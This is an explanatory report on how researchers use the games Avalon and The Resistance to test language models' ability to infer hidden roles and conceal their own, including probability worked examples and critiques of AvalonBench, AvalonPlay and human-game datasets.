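# Avalon and The Resistance as tests of role concealment and role inference by language models

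## What each player in Avalon knows

The Resistance is a party game for five to ten people in which a secret minority sabotages the group's missions while the other players try to identify the saboteurs. Avalon, a variant by the same designer, Don Eskridge, moves the story to King Arthur's court and adds roles that give players extra knowledge. The publisher, Indie Boards and Cards, lists 2012 as the release year on its product page for *The Resistance: Avalon*. The most important new role is Merlin, who is loyal to the group and knows who the saboteurs are, but whose side loses if they identify him.

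Since 2023, researchers have had language models play Avalon. The game calls for role identification (inferring other players' sides or roles from what they say and do) and role concealment (speaking and acting so that others cannot infer one's own role or private knowledge). A model that loses may have misjudged who is evil, or it may have judged correctly and then made a poor move. To tell which happened, we need some idea of what a careful player in the same seat could have worked out, which depends on what each player knows at the start and learns from later events.

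### From the deal to the quest

In a five-player game of The Resistance, three players are dealt good roles and two are dealt evil ones. (The Resistance calls the two sides "Resistance" and "spies", and calls quests "missions", but this report uses Avalon's terms for both games.) Everyone closes their eyes, then the two evil players open theirs and recognise each other. The evil players now know which side everyone is on, while each good player knows only that two of the other four are evil.

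One player starts as leader and proposes a team for the first quest. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) lists the team sizes for five players as two, three, two, three and three. Good needs three successes, and only two quests take a team of two, so good must win at least one quest with a team of three. That team must either consist of all three good players or include an evil player who chooses not to sabotage the quest.

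The players discuss whom to send, defending themselves and accusing one another, and anyone may lie. *AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023), which tests language models on the five-player game, allows only public conversation, so the two evil players cannot agree on a plan in private. All five players then vote on the team simultaneously, and everyone sees every vote. If a majority approves, the team goes; otherwise, the next player becomes leader and proposes a team.

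Experiments differ in how they handle repeated rejections. Under *The Resistance* rulebook, a tied vote counts as a rejection, and evil wins after five rejected teams in one round. In 2019 Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, kept that rule for DeepRole, a program that plays Avalon without talking. Light and colleagues and Ellawela instead send the fifth team out automatically. This lets an evil fifth leader join the quest without anyone being able to prevent it, so win rates from the two versions are not strictly comparable.

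During a quest, each team member hands in a face-down card marked success or fail. Good players must play success. Evil players may play either, and some let early quests succeed so that others will trust them later, a tactic referred to below as early passing. Someone shuffles the cards and turns them over, so the players learn how many fail cards were played but not who played them. One fail card makes a quest fail, except that the fourth quest requires at least two in games with seven or more players. Evil wins after three failed quests, and in The Resistance good wins after three successful ones.

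All players stay in the game until it ends, unlike in older games of this type such as Mafia. A fail card proves that someone on that team is evil, whatever anybody says afterwards.

### Merlin, the Assassin and the other special roles

Avalon keeps all of this but changes what some players know at the start. Good players without special knowledge are called Servants, and evil players without special powers are called Minions.

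| Role | Side | What the player learns at the start | What the player still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servant | Good | Own role only | Everyone else's side |
| Merlin | Good | Which players are evil | Which evil player is the Assassin |
| Percival | Good | Two players, one of whom is Merlin and the other Morgana | Which of the two is which, and who else is evil |
| Morgana | Evil | Who the other evil players are | Which good player is Merlin |
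| Minion | Evil | Who the other evil players are | Which good player is Merlin |
| Assassin | Evil | Who the other evil players are | Which good player is Merlin |

Larger games can add Mordred, an evil player whose allegiance Merlin does not know, and Oberon, an evil player who does not know the other evil players and whom they do not know.

The usual five-player game has Merlin, two Servants, the Assassin and one Minion. A role assignment is one way of distributing these roles among the players. Merlin could be any of the five players, the Assassin any of the remaining four, and the Minion any of the remaining three, which gives the 60 role assignments that Serrino and colleagues' program tracks. Players can rule out some of these using their own card and whatever else their role reveals, but the number left varies widely by role. A Servant still has 24 to consider. An evil player has three,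 one for each good player who might be Merlin, and Merlin has two, since he cannot tell the Assassin from the Minion.

Three successful quests no longer guarantee a win for the good side. According to Dized's online rules guide, *Ending the game and assassinating Merlin*, the evil players may then confer before the Assassin reveals his card and names one good player. If he names Merlin, evil wins. In a five-player game, an Assassin who guesses at random among the three good players is right one time in three. Light and colleagues' scripted Assassin, a bot that guesses this way, picked Merlin in 33.3% of its attempts. For five-player games, one in three is therefore the chance baseline for assassination accuracy, the share of an Assassin's guesses that hit Merlin. Six-player games have four good players, so the baseline drops to one in four. Against a random Assassin, a good team that completed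 three quests in every five-player game would still lose a third of its games.

The roles vary between experiments, and this affects what they measure. Light and colleagues use Merlin and the Assassin but leave out Percival and Morgana, as does Ellawela in five-player games. In *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* (2023), people played in groups of six, four good and two evil, with all four special roles. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Avalon's Game of Thoughts*, use the same four roles with two Servants. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, drop the special roles "to focus on detecting deception rather than producing it".

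Dropping Merlin in effect turns Avalon into The Resistance, because no good player has knowledge to hide and there is no assassination. The evil players still have to conceal their roles, but Rahimirad and colleagues' program plays only on the good side, so its results are almost entirely about role identification rather than role concealment.

### What one fail card is worth

A player's belief here means the probabilities they give to the possible role assignments. A Servant deciding whom to send on a quest can at first consider only who is evil and ignore which evil player is the Assassin.

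In a five-player game, a Servant faces four others, A, B, C and D, two of whom are evil. There are six possible evil pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Before play begins, she has no reason to think any pair more likely than another. Each player appears in three of the six pairs, so each is evil with probability 1/2.

Now A and B go on a quest without her, and one fail card turns up. C and D cannot be the evil pair, because A and B would then both be good, and good players cannot play fail. Five pairs remain, and the simplest assumption is that they are still equally likely. A is in three of them (AB, AC and AD), so A is evil with probability 3/5, and so is B. C is in two (AC and BC), so C is evil with probability 2/5, and so is D.

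This calculation uses the fail card only to rule out pairs. The Servant can learn more from the number of fail cards if they have some idea of how evil players behave. Suppose that each evil player on a quest plays fail with probability 0.7, independently of the other. If exactly one of A and B is evil, the chance of seeing exactly one fail card is 0.7. If both are evil, the chance is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, because either one could play fail while the other does not. Bayes' rule multiplies each pair's starting probability by the chance that the pair would produce what the Servant saw, then rescales the results to add up to one. The starting probabilities are all 1/6, so they cancel out.

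| Evil pair | Belief under equal weighting | Chance of exactly one fail card | Belief under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/5 | 0.42 | 0.42 / 3.22 ≈ 0.130 |
| A and C | 1/5 | 0.70 | 0.70 / 3.22 ≈ 0.217 |
| A and D | 1/5 | 0.70 | 0.70 / 3.22 ≈ 0.217 |
| B and C | 1/5 | 0.70 | 0.70 / 3.22 ≈ 0.217 |
| B and D | 1/5 | 0.70 | 0.70 / 3.22 ≈ 0.217 |
| C and D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the pairs that contain A gives a probability of (0.42 + 0.70 + 0.70) / 3.22, or about 0.57, that A is evil. For C it is (0.70 + 0.70) / 3.22, or about 0.43. These probabilities differ from 3/5 and 2/5 because two evil players on the same quest would often have played two fail cards. Seeing only one fail card makes AB somewhat less likely, and AB is the pair that made A and B seem more likely to be evil than C and D.

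The gap between the two answers depends entirely on how evil players are assumed to play. If an evil player fails a quest with probability p, the probability that A is evil is (2 − p) / (3 − p). At p = 1 this is 1/2, because two evil players would always play two fail cards, so a single fail card rules out AB. At p = 0.5 it is exactly 3/5, the same as equal weighting. Equal weighting is also correct when evil players always play one fail card between them, as the scripted bots in AvalonBench do. Servants who answer 0.60 and 0.57 may therefore both be reasoning well from different assumptions about their opponents. A Servant who gives C and D the higher probability on this evidence is wrong for any p between 0 and 1.

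Serrino and colleagues build the same two steps into DeepRole. The program updates its belief over all 60 role assignments by Bayes' rule, using each player's expected strategy, and then sets the probability of any assignment that contradicts the record to zero. It needs the second step because it calculates probabilities for each player separately, and could otherwise leave some probability on an assignment in which both players on a quest with a fail card are good.

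Language models have made mistakes on simpler calculations than the one above. Rahimirad and colleagues posed a case in which two of five players are evil, a team of Alice and Bob has failed, and a team of Carol and Dave has also failed. Each failure needs an evil player, so there is one in each team, and Eve, who went on neither quest, must be good. The question also gave a 70% chance of failing a quest, but this doesn't affect the answer because the evidence is equally likely under each of the four remaining pairs. Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave therefore each have a 0.5 probability of being evil. The sample answer wrongly gave Eve 0.5 as well. Rahimirad and colleagues report that versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which are designed to reason at length before answering, failed to identify Eve as good, while larger models got it right. The error comes from losing track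 of how many evil players there are, not from difficulty with lying or reading people.

### Reading other players

Fail cards are rare, so most of the evidence about roles comes from proposals, votes and talk. A player can use this evidence only by asking why someone would have acted that way. This requires first-order perspective-taking, which means working out what another player knows, believes or wants.

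In the standard example, Percival knows that two players, X and Y, are Merlin and Morgana, but not which is which. X becomes leader and proposes a team that includes Y. If X were Merlin, he would know that Y is evil and would want to keep Y off the quest. Morgana has no such reason to avoid Merlin, and may want to be seen with good players. So X is probably Morgana and Y is probably Merlin. Percival infers this from what each player would have known when choosing the team, without needing to see a fail card.

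Wang and colleagues describe a game in which Morgana proposed a team containing Merlin, but the model playing Percival did not infer from this which player was which. In another game, the model correctly named Players 1 and 6 as the two candidates but later wrote as though they were Players 3 and 6. Two examples can't show how often such errors happen, and the models date from 2023. The errors are different, however, because in the second game the model failed to retain a fact it had from the start.

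Wang and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that Merlin would never propose a team that includes Morgana. Light and colleagues list a trick that human players use, in which Merlin deliberately sends out an all-evil team. The evil players cannot agree in private on who should play fail, so usually they all do, and the number of fail cards exposes them. Percival should therefore weigh how likely Merlin and Morgana each are to propose a team that includes the other. Suppose, for illustration, that Morgana leads a team of three in a six-player game and picks her two companions at random, so that she includes Merlin with probability 0.4, and that Merlin would include Morgana one time in twenty. If Percival starts at even odds, the probability that the proposer is Morgana is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or about 0.89. That is strong evidence, but it would be weaker if Merlin were known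 to favor the trick.

Second-order perspective-taking is working out what another player believes about oneself or one's own beliefs. Merlin needs it almost every time he speaks, because he has to steer the Servants away from evil players, and any useful hint may also reveal his identity to the Assassin. Servants can use it too. Light and colleagues note that Servants commonly pretend to have secret knowledge so that the Assassin will mistake one of them for Merlin.

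They also give an example of a Merlin who neglected it. In a five-player game, Players 1, 2 and 3 went on a quest that produced one fail card. Player 3 then announced that Players 1 and 2 were evil, because both had voted for the team, and that Player 0 was probably good for having voted against it. He asked for a team of Players 0, 3 and 4. Player 2, the Assassin, correctly named Player 3 as Merlin because the analysis was too accurate to have come from a Servant.

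The probabilities for the fail card support the Assassin's reasoning here. A Servant in Player 3's seat would know that the card was not her own, and would face the same five possible pairs of evil players as before, with Players 1 and 2 in place of A and B. If the pairs are weighted equally, there is a one in five chance that Players 1 and 2 are both evil, and at a fail rate of 0.7 they are the least likely pair. The votes might reasonably raise that probability, but hardly to certainty. Player 3 had spoken with more confidence than the public evidence justified, and the Assassin could see that. To stay hidden, Merlin has to keep track of both what he believes and what a Servant in his seat would believe.

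### How a language model takes a seat

A model plays by answering prompts. In Light and colleagues' set-up, each prompt contains the rules, the model's role and private knowledge, a summary of the game so far, the current discussion and a request for one decision. The model writes out its reasoning step by step before each move (chain-of-thought prompting), and another model call converts its answer into a move that the game software can read. Ellawela's players, which run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, also receive their role knowledge and the record of quests, votes and discussion, and can reason before acting.

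The wording of the prompt can affect play. Light and colleagues' rules text advises players to reveal their true identity only rarely, but the line that assigns each model its role also tells it not to "pretend to be other roles throughout the game". Taken literally, this forbids evil players from posing as good, which is their main task, so some of the evil players who gave themselves away in those games may have been following this instruction.

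## AvalonBench and winning as a measure of skill

The prompt with that instruction comes from AvalonBench, the starting point for much of the later work on Avalon. Light, Cai and colleagues released it in October 2023 with the paper *From Text to Tactic*. It consists of software that runs the five-player game, scripted bots for every role, and prompts that let a language model take any seat. AgentBench, a wider collection of tests for language models that act as agents, has since added the Avalon task.

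The basic experiment puts one language model in a game with four bots and counts how often the model's side wins. If that side wins more often than it does with a bot in the same seat, the model is presumably the better player. The published results are harder to interpret than that, partly because of how the bots play and partly because there were so few games.

### One model among four bots

Besides choosing moves, the model has to speak and keep its own record of the game. A game can have up to 25 rounds of discussion, or about 5,000 words if every player speaks two sentences a round, which was too much for GPT-3.5 to take in at every step. So the model writes a new summary from its previous one, the latest discussion and the quest's result, and the next prompt includes this summary instead of the full history. In each discussion, the leader speaks first and last, and the other players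 each get one sentence in a fixed order.

The summaries can introduce errors. In one that Light and colleagues print, Merlin lists himself and two others as good and Player 4 as the Minion, then writes that the group has yet to work out Player 1's role, even though his prompt names both evil players and Player 1 is the only player without a role in his list. In another, a Servant lists Players 1 and 4 as the evil pair, although every quest had succeeded and the summary contains no evidence against either. Merlin can recover from his mistake because the role prompt repeats his private knowledge each time, but the Servant gets no such correction.

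The models also don't see the voting record. The bots ignore votes, so Light and colleagues gave the models only the quest results to keep the comparison fair.

The Servant bot starts with the six possible evil pairs among the other four players and treats them as equally likely. When a quest produces k fail cards, the bot rules out every pair that would put fewer than k evil players on that quest's team. It then scores each possible team by adding up the probabilities of the remaining pairs that include none of its members, and votes only for teams with the highest score. If teams tie, it prefers one that contains the last successful team or is contained in it.

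In the earlier example, the Servant stays behind while A and B go on the first quest, and she sees one fail card. The bot in her seat rules out C and D as the evil pair and gives each of the other five pairs a probability of 1/5. The second quest needs three players. Any team without her must include an evil player, since only two of the other four are good, and so must the team of her, A and B. That leaves five teams. Each has no evil players in exactly one of the five remaining cases, so the bot will approve any of them, with a 1/5 chance that the team is all good.

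The Servant bot's reasoning is sound, but it ignores useful evidence. The bot rules out nothing after a successful quest, because evil players might have chosen to play success. However, the scripted Assassin always plays fail, and the scripted Minion plays fail unless the Assassin is on the same team, so every team with an evil member fails. A player who noticed this could treat everyone on a successful quest as good. Matching the Servant bot is therefore not a high standard.

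The bots also vote by fixed rules. Both evil bots approve any team that includes an evil player, and the Merlin bot approves only teams that include none. (Light and colleagues point out that an Assassin who watched the votes could easily spot this Merlin.) On the first quest, each Servant approves only teams that include her, so only two kinds of team can get three votes. A team of two Servants gets their votes and Merlin's, and a team of one Servant and one evil player gets that Servant's vote and both evil votes. A team of Merlin and a Servant gets only their own two votes.

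A language model in a Servant's seat upsets this balance. If it tends to agree with proposals, it supplies the third vote for teams that the bots would have voted down, either Merlin with an evil player or even both evil players together. It also cannot make up for this by arguing well, because nothing it says affects a bot's moves. Light and colleagues conclude that language models lack the persuasion and negotiation skills that Avalon needs, but a game against these bots cannot test that.

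### What the tables report

Light and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. They state that they ran 30 games with GPT-3.5, 10 with Llama 2 and 1,000 with bots in every seat. Here are the results with the model as Assassin and bots everywhere else:

| Player in the Assassin's seat | Evil won by failing three quests | Evil won by naming Merlin | Total evil wins | Assassination accuracy |
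|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 42.7% | 19.1% | 61.8% | 33.3% |
| GPT-3.5, no discussion | 20.0% | 6.7% | 26.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5, with discussion | 0.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, with discussion | 0.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

For the Servant's seat, they also report deduction accuracy, the share of players whose side the model names correctly when asked directly. The last column below converts this figure to count only the other four players, assuming that the model always calls itself good.

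| Player in the Servant's seat | Good wins | Deduction accuracy | Accuracy on the other four players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 38.2% | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| GPT-3.5, no discussion | 11.1% | 60.7% | 50.8% |
| GPT-3.5, with discussion | 22.2% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, with discussion | 13.3% | 68.0% | 60.0% |

GPT-3.5 with discussion won less often than the Servant bot, even though it identified players' sides slightly more accurately. Light and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models deduce well but make poor decisions, which would largely explain why they lose. The figures need checking before anyone relies on this interpretation.

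Some of the win rates don't fit the stated number of games. Six wins in 30 games is 20.0% and seven is 23.3%, so 22.2% is impossible, as is 11.1%. Six and three wins in 27 games would give those two rates. Llama 2's 13.3% cannot come from 10 games, though it could come from 15 or 30. Light and colleagues may have dropped some games or averaged several batches, but they do not explain the discrepancy.

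The deduction scores, however, do match whole numbers of correct answers. GPT-3.5's 76.0% is 114 correct answers out of 150, its 60.7% is 91 out of 150, and Llama 2's 68.0% is 34 out of 50. Thirty games give 150 answers only if the model judges all five players, including itself. If it judged only the other four, there would be 120 answers, and no whole number of correct answers would give 76.0% or 60.7%.

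The formula and the prompt point the same way. For a Servant j,

DeductionAcc(j) = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[side that j assigns to player i = true side of player i],

where the term in square brackets counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of players. The prompt asks for the probability that each player is good, "from Player 0 to Player 4". An answer of 0.5 or more counts as good, and anything lower as evil.

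Since three of the five players are good, calling everyone good scores 60%. GPT-3.5 without discussion got 91 answers right out of 150, one more than this strategy would have. The scoring threshold adds to the problem, because the prompt tells the model to answer 0.5 if it is unsure, and 0.5 counts as good. In a sample answer that Light and colleagues print, a Servant gives three players, including itself, 0.95 and the other two 0.50. If those two were the evil pair, the model would have rated both evil players below all the good ones but still scored 60%, the same as a model that answered 0.5 for everyone.

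The comparison with the bot is also weak because it rests on so few games. GPT-3.5's 22.2% win rate with discussion, over about 30 games, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 40%, which just includes the bot's 38.2%. An experimenter would need about 65 games for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. The difference in deduction accuracy, 76.0% against 71.8%, is about six answers in 150, and answers from the same game are not independent. The evidence is firmer for games without discussion, where GPT-3.5 won 11.1%, clearly worse than the bot, and its deduction was at chance.

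### Whose skill the Assassin's score measures

As Assassin with discussion, GPT-3.5 won slightly more often than the bot, 66.7% of games against 61.8%, but its wins came about differently. The bot's side won 42.7% of its games by failing three quests, a rate that would give about 13 such wins in 30 games. GPT-3.5's side had none in its 30 games, and all 20 of its wins came from naming Merlin.

The scripted Minion may be part of the reason. It plays success whenever the Assassin is on the same team, leaving the sabotage to him. If the model playing the Assassin also plays success, the quest succeeds even though both evil players are on it. A human Minion would probably notice after the first time and start playing fail.

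The model assassinated Merlin at twice the chance rate of one in three, but this is less impressive than it looks because an Assassin could sometimes identify Merlin just by reading the discussion. The bots, including Merlin, cannot produce language, so Light and colleagues used separate calls to the same language model, GPT-3.5, to write their lines. Each call received the bot's role but did not choose its moves, and GPT-3.5 was bad at concealing the role. In the sample discussions, a Merlin recommends a team and adds that "as Merlin, I can provide valuable insight and guidance", and some players' lines open with their role in brackets.

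Light and colleagues suspect the same thing, and the results from games without discussion support them. In those games, GPT-3.5 found Merlin about twice in 24 attempts, while random guessing among the good players would have found him about eight times. Someone guessing at random among all five players would do that badly about one time in nine, so the model may not have used the information in its prompt about which players were evil. The rise in the Servant's deduction accuracy from 60.7% to 76.0% could have the same source, since the way the evil bots spoke also revealed their roles.

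Light and colleagues also ran 60 games with GPT-3.5 in all five seats. Evil won 83.3% of them. In 29 games, evil won by making three quests fail. Good completed three quests in the other 31, but the Assassin then identified Merlin in 21 of those, leaving good with 10 wins. The Assassin's success rate of 68% was almost exactly the same as against the bots. GPT-3.5 spoke as Merlin in both settings, so similar rates are what one would expect if Merlin's slips determine whether the Assassin succeeds.

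### Later scores

Light and colleagues later posted results from a new version of the code on the project's website. Over 20 games each, GPT-3.5-turbo won 15% with a deduction accuracy of 54%, and GPT-4-turbo won 20% with an accuracy of 55%. One GPT-3.5 game failed to produce a valid result, and the averages seem to count it as a loss with no correct answers. Excluding it would raise that model's accuracy to about 57%. Both models still fall short of the 60% they would get by calling everyone good, although 20 games are too few to establish a real difference. These results do not reproduce the original paper's notable combination of good deduction and a low win rate.

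*Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) also used the benchmark, with the model playing Merlin. Hong and colleagues first ran 2,500 games with bots that chose their moves by rules and used GPT-3.5 for their speech. The Merlin bot won 21.4% of these games. GPT-4, with a standard prompt that asks for reasoning before each move, won 21 games out of 100, no better than the bot, while the method that Hong and colleagues trained won 47.

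Good won 38.2% of the 1,000 all-bot games that Light and colleagues ran, but the bots' win rate dropped to 21.4% over 2,500 games. Luck cannot account for that drop, so something in the code, the rules or the Assassin must have changed. Comparing GPT-4's 21% with GPT-3.5's 22.2% therefore doesn't show whether the newer model made progress, because the two models sat in different seats and apparently faced different opposition.

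### Side advantage, company and luck

A win rate depends on how hard the game is for each side, which is not obvious. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) tests trained agents against GPT-5.4, breaks down the results by role, and calls Avalon structurally harder for good. On the project website, Light and colleagues likewise compare evil's advantage in the GPT-3.5 games to the record of human beginners, though they cite no data for the comparison.

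Under perfect play, good can have the advantage instead. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) computes exact values for small versions of Avalon and finds that good should win two thirds of five-player games with Merlin as the only special role. Good would win at the same rate if it completed three quests every time and the Assassin then guessed at random. Changing only the special roles can make evil the favorite, since good's win rate falls to 30% with no special roles and to about 41% with Merlin and Mordred.

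These values assume that good players can exchange private messages, which lets them coordinate as if a trusted referee were collecting their information and giving out instructions. AvalonBench allows only public talk, so good's true value there may well be lower than two thirds, and language models shouldn't be held to that figure. But good won only 16.7% of games in GPT-3.5's self-play, a gap large enough to make the rules a doubtful explanation. Evil can win many of those games just because Merlin announces his role.

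A player's results also depend on the other players. In the games with discussion, GPT-3.5's side never won by failing quests when the model was Assassin among bots, but evil won that way in 48.3% of the games when GPT-3.5 filled every seat. GPT-3.5 played the Assassin in both cases, but the other four players changed. The Minion no longer deferred to the Assassin, and the good players were worse than the bots at keeping evil off quests, so neither number measures the skill of one player. Ellawela notes that AvalonBench also treats each game as separate, which gives a model no chance to learn the habits of the players around it.

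Luck also affects who wins, through the Assassin's guess and a Servant's first choice of companions. Over 30 games, a player whose true win rate is 50% will often finish anywhere between 40% and 60%.

### AvalonPlay and the leader's choice

One way to reduce these problems is to score a decision instead of the whole game. In AvalonPlay, *Cooperation on the Fly* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, December 2023) focuses on the leader, who has to pick a team without knowing whom to trust. The paper studies "ad hoc teamwork", meaning cooperation with unfamiliar partners and no agreed plan.

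Seven language models play the game. Merlin, Percival and two Servants are good, while Morgana, the Assassin and a Minion are evil. The leader names a team, the players discuss it, and everyone votes in secret. Good players on the quest must then play success and evil players must play fail, so evil players cannot play success on early quests. One fail card is enough to fail any of the first three quests, but the fourth and fifth need two, which helps the good side. The usual rules require two only for the fourth. The game ends with an assassination, which does not count towards the score.

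Shi and colleagues report the share of games in which good completes three quests, the share of all quests that succeed, and team selection accuracy, which is how often a good leader picks a team whose quest succeeds. They first matched GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-13B against one another, with 30 games for each pairing. The more advanced models did better as good, and GPT-4 did best. They then put GPT-4 in all seven seats and varied how it played, again with 30 games per version:

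| Version of GPT-4 | Games won by good | Quests won by good | Team selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with discussion | 50.0% | 51.3% | 64.0% |
| Standard, without discussion | 46.6% | 48.0% | 69.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 53.3% | 54.7% | 70.7% |
| Reasoning interleaved with actions | 50.0% | 52.6% | 63.4% |
| CodeAct | 63.3% | 59.3% | 83.0% |

These win rates are not directly comparable with AvalonBench's. If evil guessed at random which of the four good players was Merlin whenever good was about to win, a 50% win rate for good would fall to 37.5%.

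Discussion made almost no difference, adding one win in 30 games while team selection got slightly worse. Shi and colleagues think this is because players already learn a good deal from quest results, and because they make false statements by mistake during discussion. In one game, a GPT-4 player said Player 6 had not been on a quest recently, when Player 6 had been on the successful quest in the previous round.

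GPT-4's teams also succeeded more often in later rounds, which Shi and colleagues interpret as a sign that it was learning from what it saw. The rules alone produce some of this rise. Suppose a good leader with no information puts himself on the team and picks the others at random. In the second and third quests, which take three players, his team succeeds one time in five. The fourth and fifth take four players but can succeed with one evil member, so his team succeeds half the time. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 played under the same rules and did not improve, so GPT-4 may have learned something too, but the increase overstates how much. Averaged over all five quests, the random leader succeeds 38% of the time, and every version of GPT-4 in the table did much better.

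Shi and colleagues added CodeAct, which gives the leader a list of facts from earlier rounds and prompts it to write a short Python program that picks the players most likely to be good. Compared with step-by-step reasoning, CodeAct raised team selection accuracy by 12 percentage points but led to only three more wins in 30 games, which could easily be chance. Leaders on both sides take turns, and good players still have to approve the right teams, so a better choice by one leader has only a limited effect on who wins.

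Even the narrower measure can reward a mistake. In a worked example from Shi and colleagues, Players 2, 4 and 7 are known to be good and Player 1 is known to be evil. Exactly one of Players 1 and 3 is evil, so Player 3 must also be good. Those are all four good players, so Players 5 and 6 must be evil. The program identifies only two evil players, although its prompt specifies three, and marks Player 6 as good. It then sends Players 2, 3, 4 and 6. In the fifth round that team would succeed anyway, because one fail card is no longer enough to stop it, and the leader would get full credit for the choice.

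## Role identification from talk and votes

AvalonPlay narrows the test to one choice by one player. Researchers can also test a model without having it play, by giving it the record of a finished game and asking who held which role. The record may include some or all of the discussion, proposals, votes and quest results. The model usually answers after each round, using only the record up to that point.

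An observer like this never has to speak, vote or hide anything, so a bad move cannot explain a wrong answer. Every model also reads the same games, which removes the differences in luck, teammates and opponents that made win rates hard to compare. The observer still has to keep track of a long conversation and work out why people spoke and voted as they did, although some of them were lying. Unlike a player, it cannot question a suspect or send a doubtful pair on a quest to see what happens, so it has only the evidence that other people chose to produce.

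Role-identification scores for an outside observer and a Servant are not directly comparable, because the Servant knows she is good. In a six-player game with two evil players, the outsider starts with 15 possible evil pairs and the Servant with ten.

### Scoring the answers

Accuracy means little without the base rate. In AvalonBench, for example, calling every player good gives a deduction accuracy of 60%. The problem is worse for identifying Merlin, because only one player has that role. Suppose an observer has to say whether each of six players is Merlin. Always answering no is 83% accurate but never finds him. Naming one player at random finds him one time in six, but its average accuracy is lower, at 72%, because each wrong guess mislabels both Merlin and the player named.

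The F1 score avoids this by giving no credit for correctly saying no. It combines precision, the share of players named as Merlin who really are Merlin, with recall, the share of real Merlins that the observer names:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The observer that never names anyone scores 0, and the random guesser scores about 0.17. But F1 can reward naming too many players. An observer that calls all six players Merlin has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/6, which gives an F1 of 0.29, although it has no more information than the random guesser. Calling all six players evil gives an F1 of 0.50 for finding evil players.

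Neither score measures how sure the observer was. An observer is calibrated if, for example, claims it gives a 70% chance turn out true about 70% of the time. The Brier score penalises poor calibration. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. Giving each of six players a 1/6 chance of being Merlin scores 0.139. Putting 0.9 on one player and 0.02 on each of the others scores 0.002 if that player is Merlin and 0.295 if not. An observer this confident has to be right more than 53% of the time to get a better average score than one that gives every player an equal chance.

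*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) applies the Brier score to a different game, in which one of the opponent's pieces is secretly the Regent. It compares models' stated probabilities with an even spread over the opponent's remaining pieces. One of its measures counts only pieces the model captures, which is a biased sample because an easily captured piece is less likely to be the Regent. Avalon results could be biased in a similar way if players were asked for their beliefs only when they accused someone.

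The answers in the Avalon datasets below are mostly names or labels, so the main scores do not measure calibration. Rahimirad and colleagues do keep probabilities over role assignments, but in a program outside the language model.

### Twenty games between people

Simon Stepputtis and colleagues released a dataset of human games with their 2023 paper, *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon*. Thirty people played 20 six-player games, typing in turns, and wrote 2,384 messages. Games took 72 minutes on average. Players recorded their beliefs about one another's roles as they played. The dataset labels each message by persuasion strategy, and also labels untruthful messages from evil players by type of lie.

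Stepputtis and colleagues set aside six games for testing and used the other 14 to fine-tune two of their models. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-2-13B to label each player, from an outsider's point of view, as Merlin, good (any other good player) or evil. The input was the chat, the game state (quest results, teams and votes, written out as text) or both.

They also varied how the models received earlier rounds. In the full-history version, each prompt contained everything so far and averaged about 2,800 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the carried-beliefs version, the prompt contained the current round's chat and the model's list of labels from the previous round, which cut the average to about 970 tokens. For comparison, three people who had not played in a test game read its log and labelled the players.

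The table gives F1 scores. The row for using one label for everyone is calculated from the number of players in each role.

| Reader | Evil, full history | Evil, carried beliefs | Merlin, full history | Merlin, carried beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, chat | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4, game state | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4, both | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| GPT-3.5, chat | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
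| GPT-3.5, game state | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5, both | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Random guessing | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Same label for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| People | 0.72 | n/a | 0.33 | n/a |

Chat helped GPT-4 find evil players more than the game state did. With the full game state alone, it did no better than guessing, and adding the state to the chat raised its score only from 0.55 to 0.58. The state contains useful evidence, since every failed quest rules out some evil pairs. *CSP4SDG* (2025) tests a program that treats quests and votes as constraints on who can hold which role, and finds that they give "a solid but bounded signal" even in games with no dialogue. GPT-4 evidently made little use of this evidence. *CSP4SDG* also reports that language models did poorly on Stepputtis's games even with accurate hints from the program, and suggests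 that unfiltered dialogue overwhelmed them.

People were clearly better than any model at finding evil players. GPT-4's best score was 0.58, not far above the 0.50 for calling everyone evil. The scores for ordinary good players are even weaker evidence of skill, because GPT-4's best was 0.68 and calling everyone good would have scored 0.67.

Stepputtis and colleagues point out that GPT-4 scored higher than people at identifying Merlin, 0.36 against 0.33. But its score fell to 0.05 when it saw the game state as well as the same chat. Llama 2 scored 0 on Merlin with every input until fine-tuning raised its score to between 0.23 and 0.27. The test games included only six Merlins, so none of these differences is reliable.

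Carrying beliefs forward lowered GPT-4's score for evil players with all three inputs, although GPT-3.5's results were mixed. One likely reason for GPT-4's drop is that the list of beliefs keeps only labels, so a faint suspicion and a near certainty both become "evil" in the next prompt. The model also can no longer check the messages that led to either.

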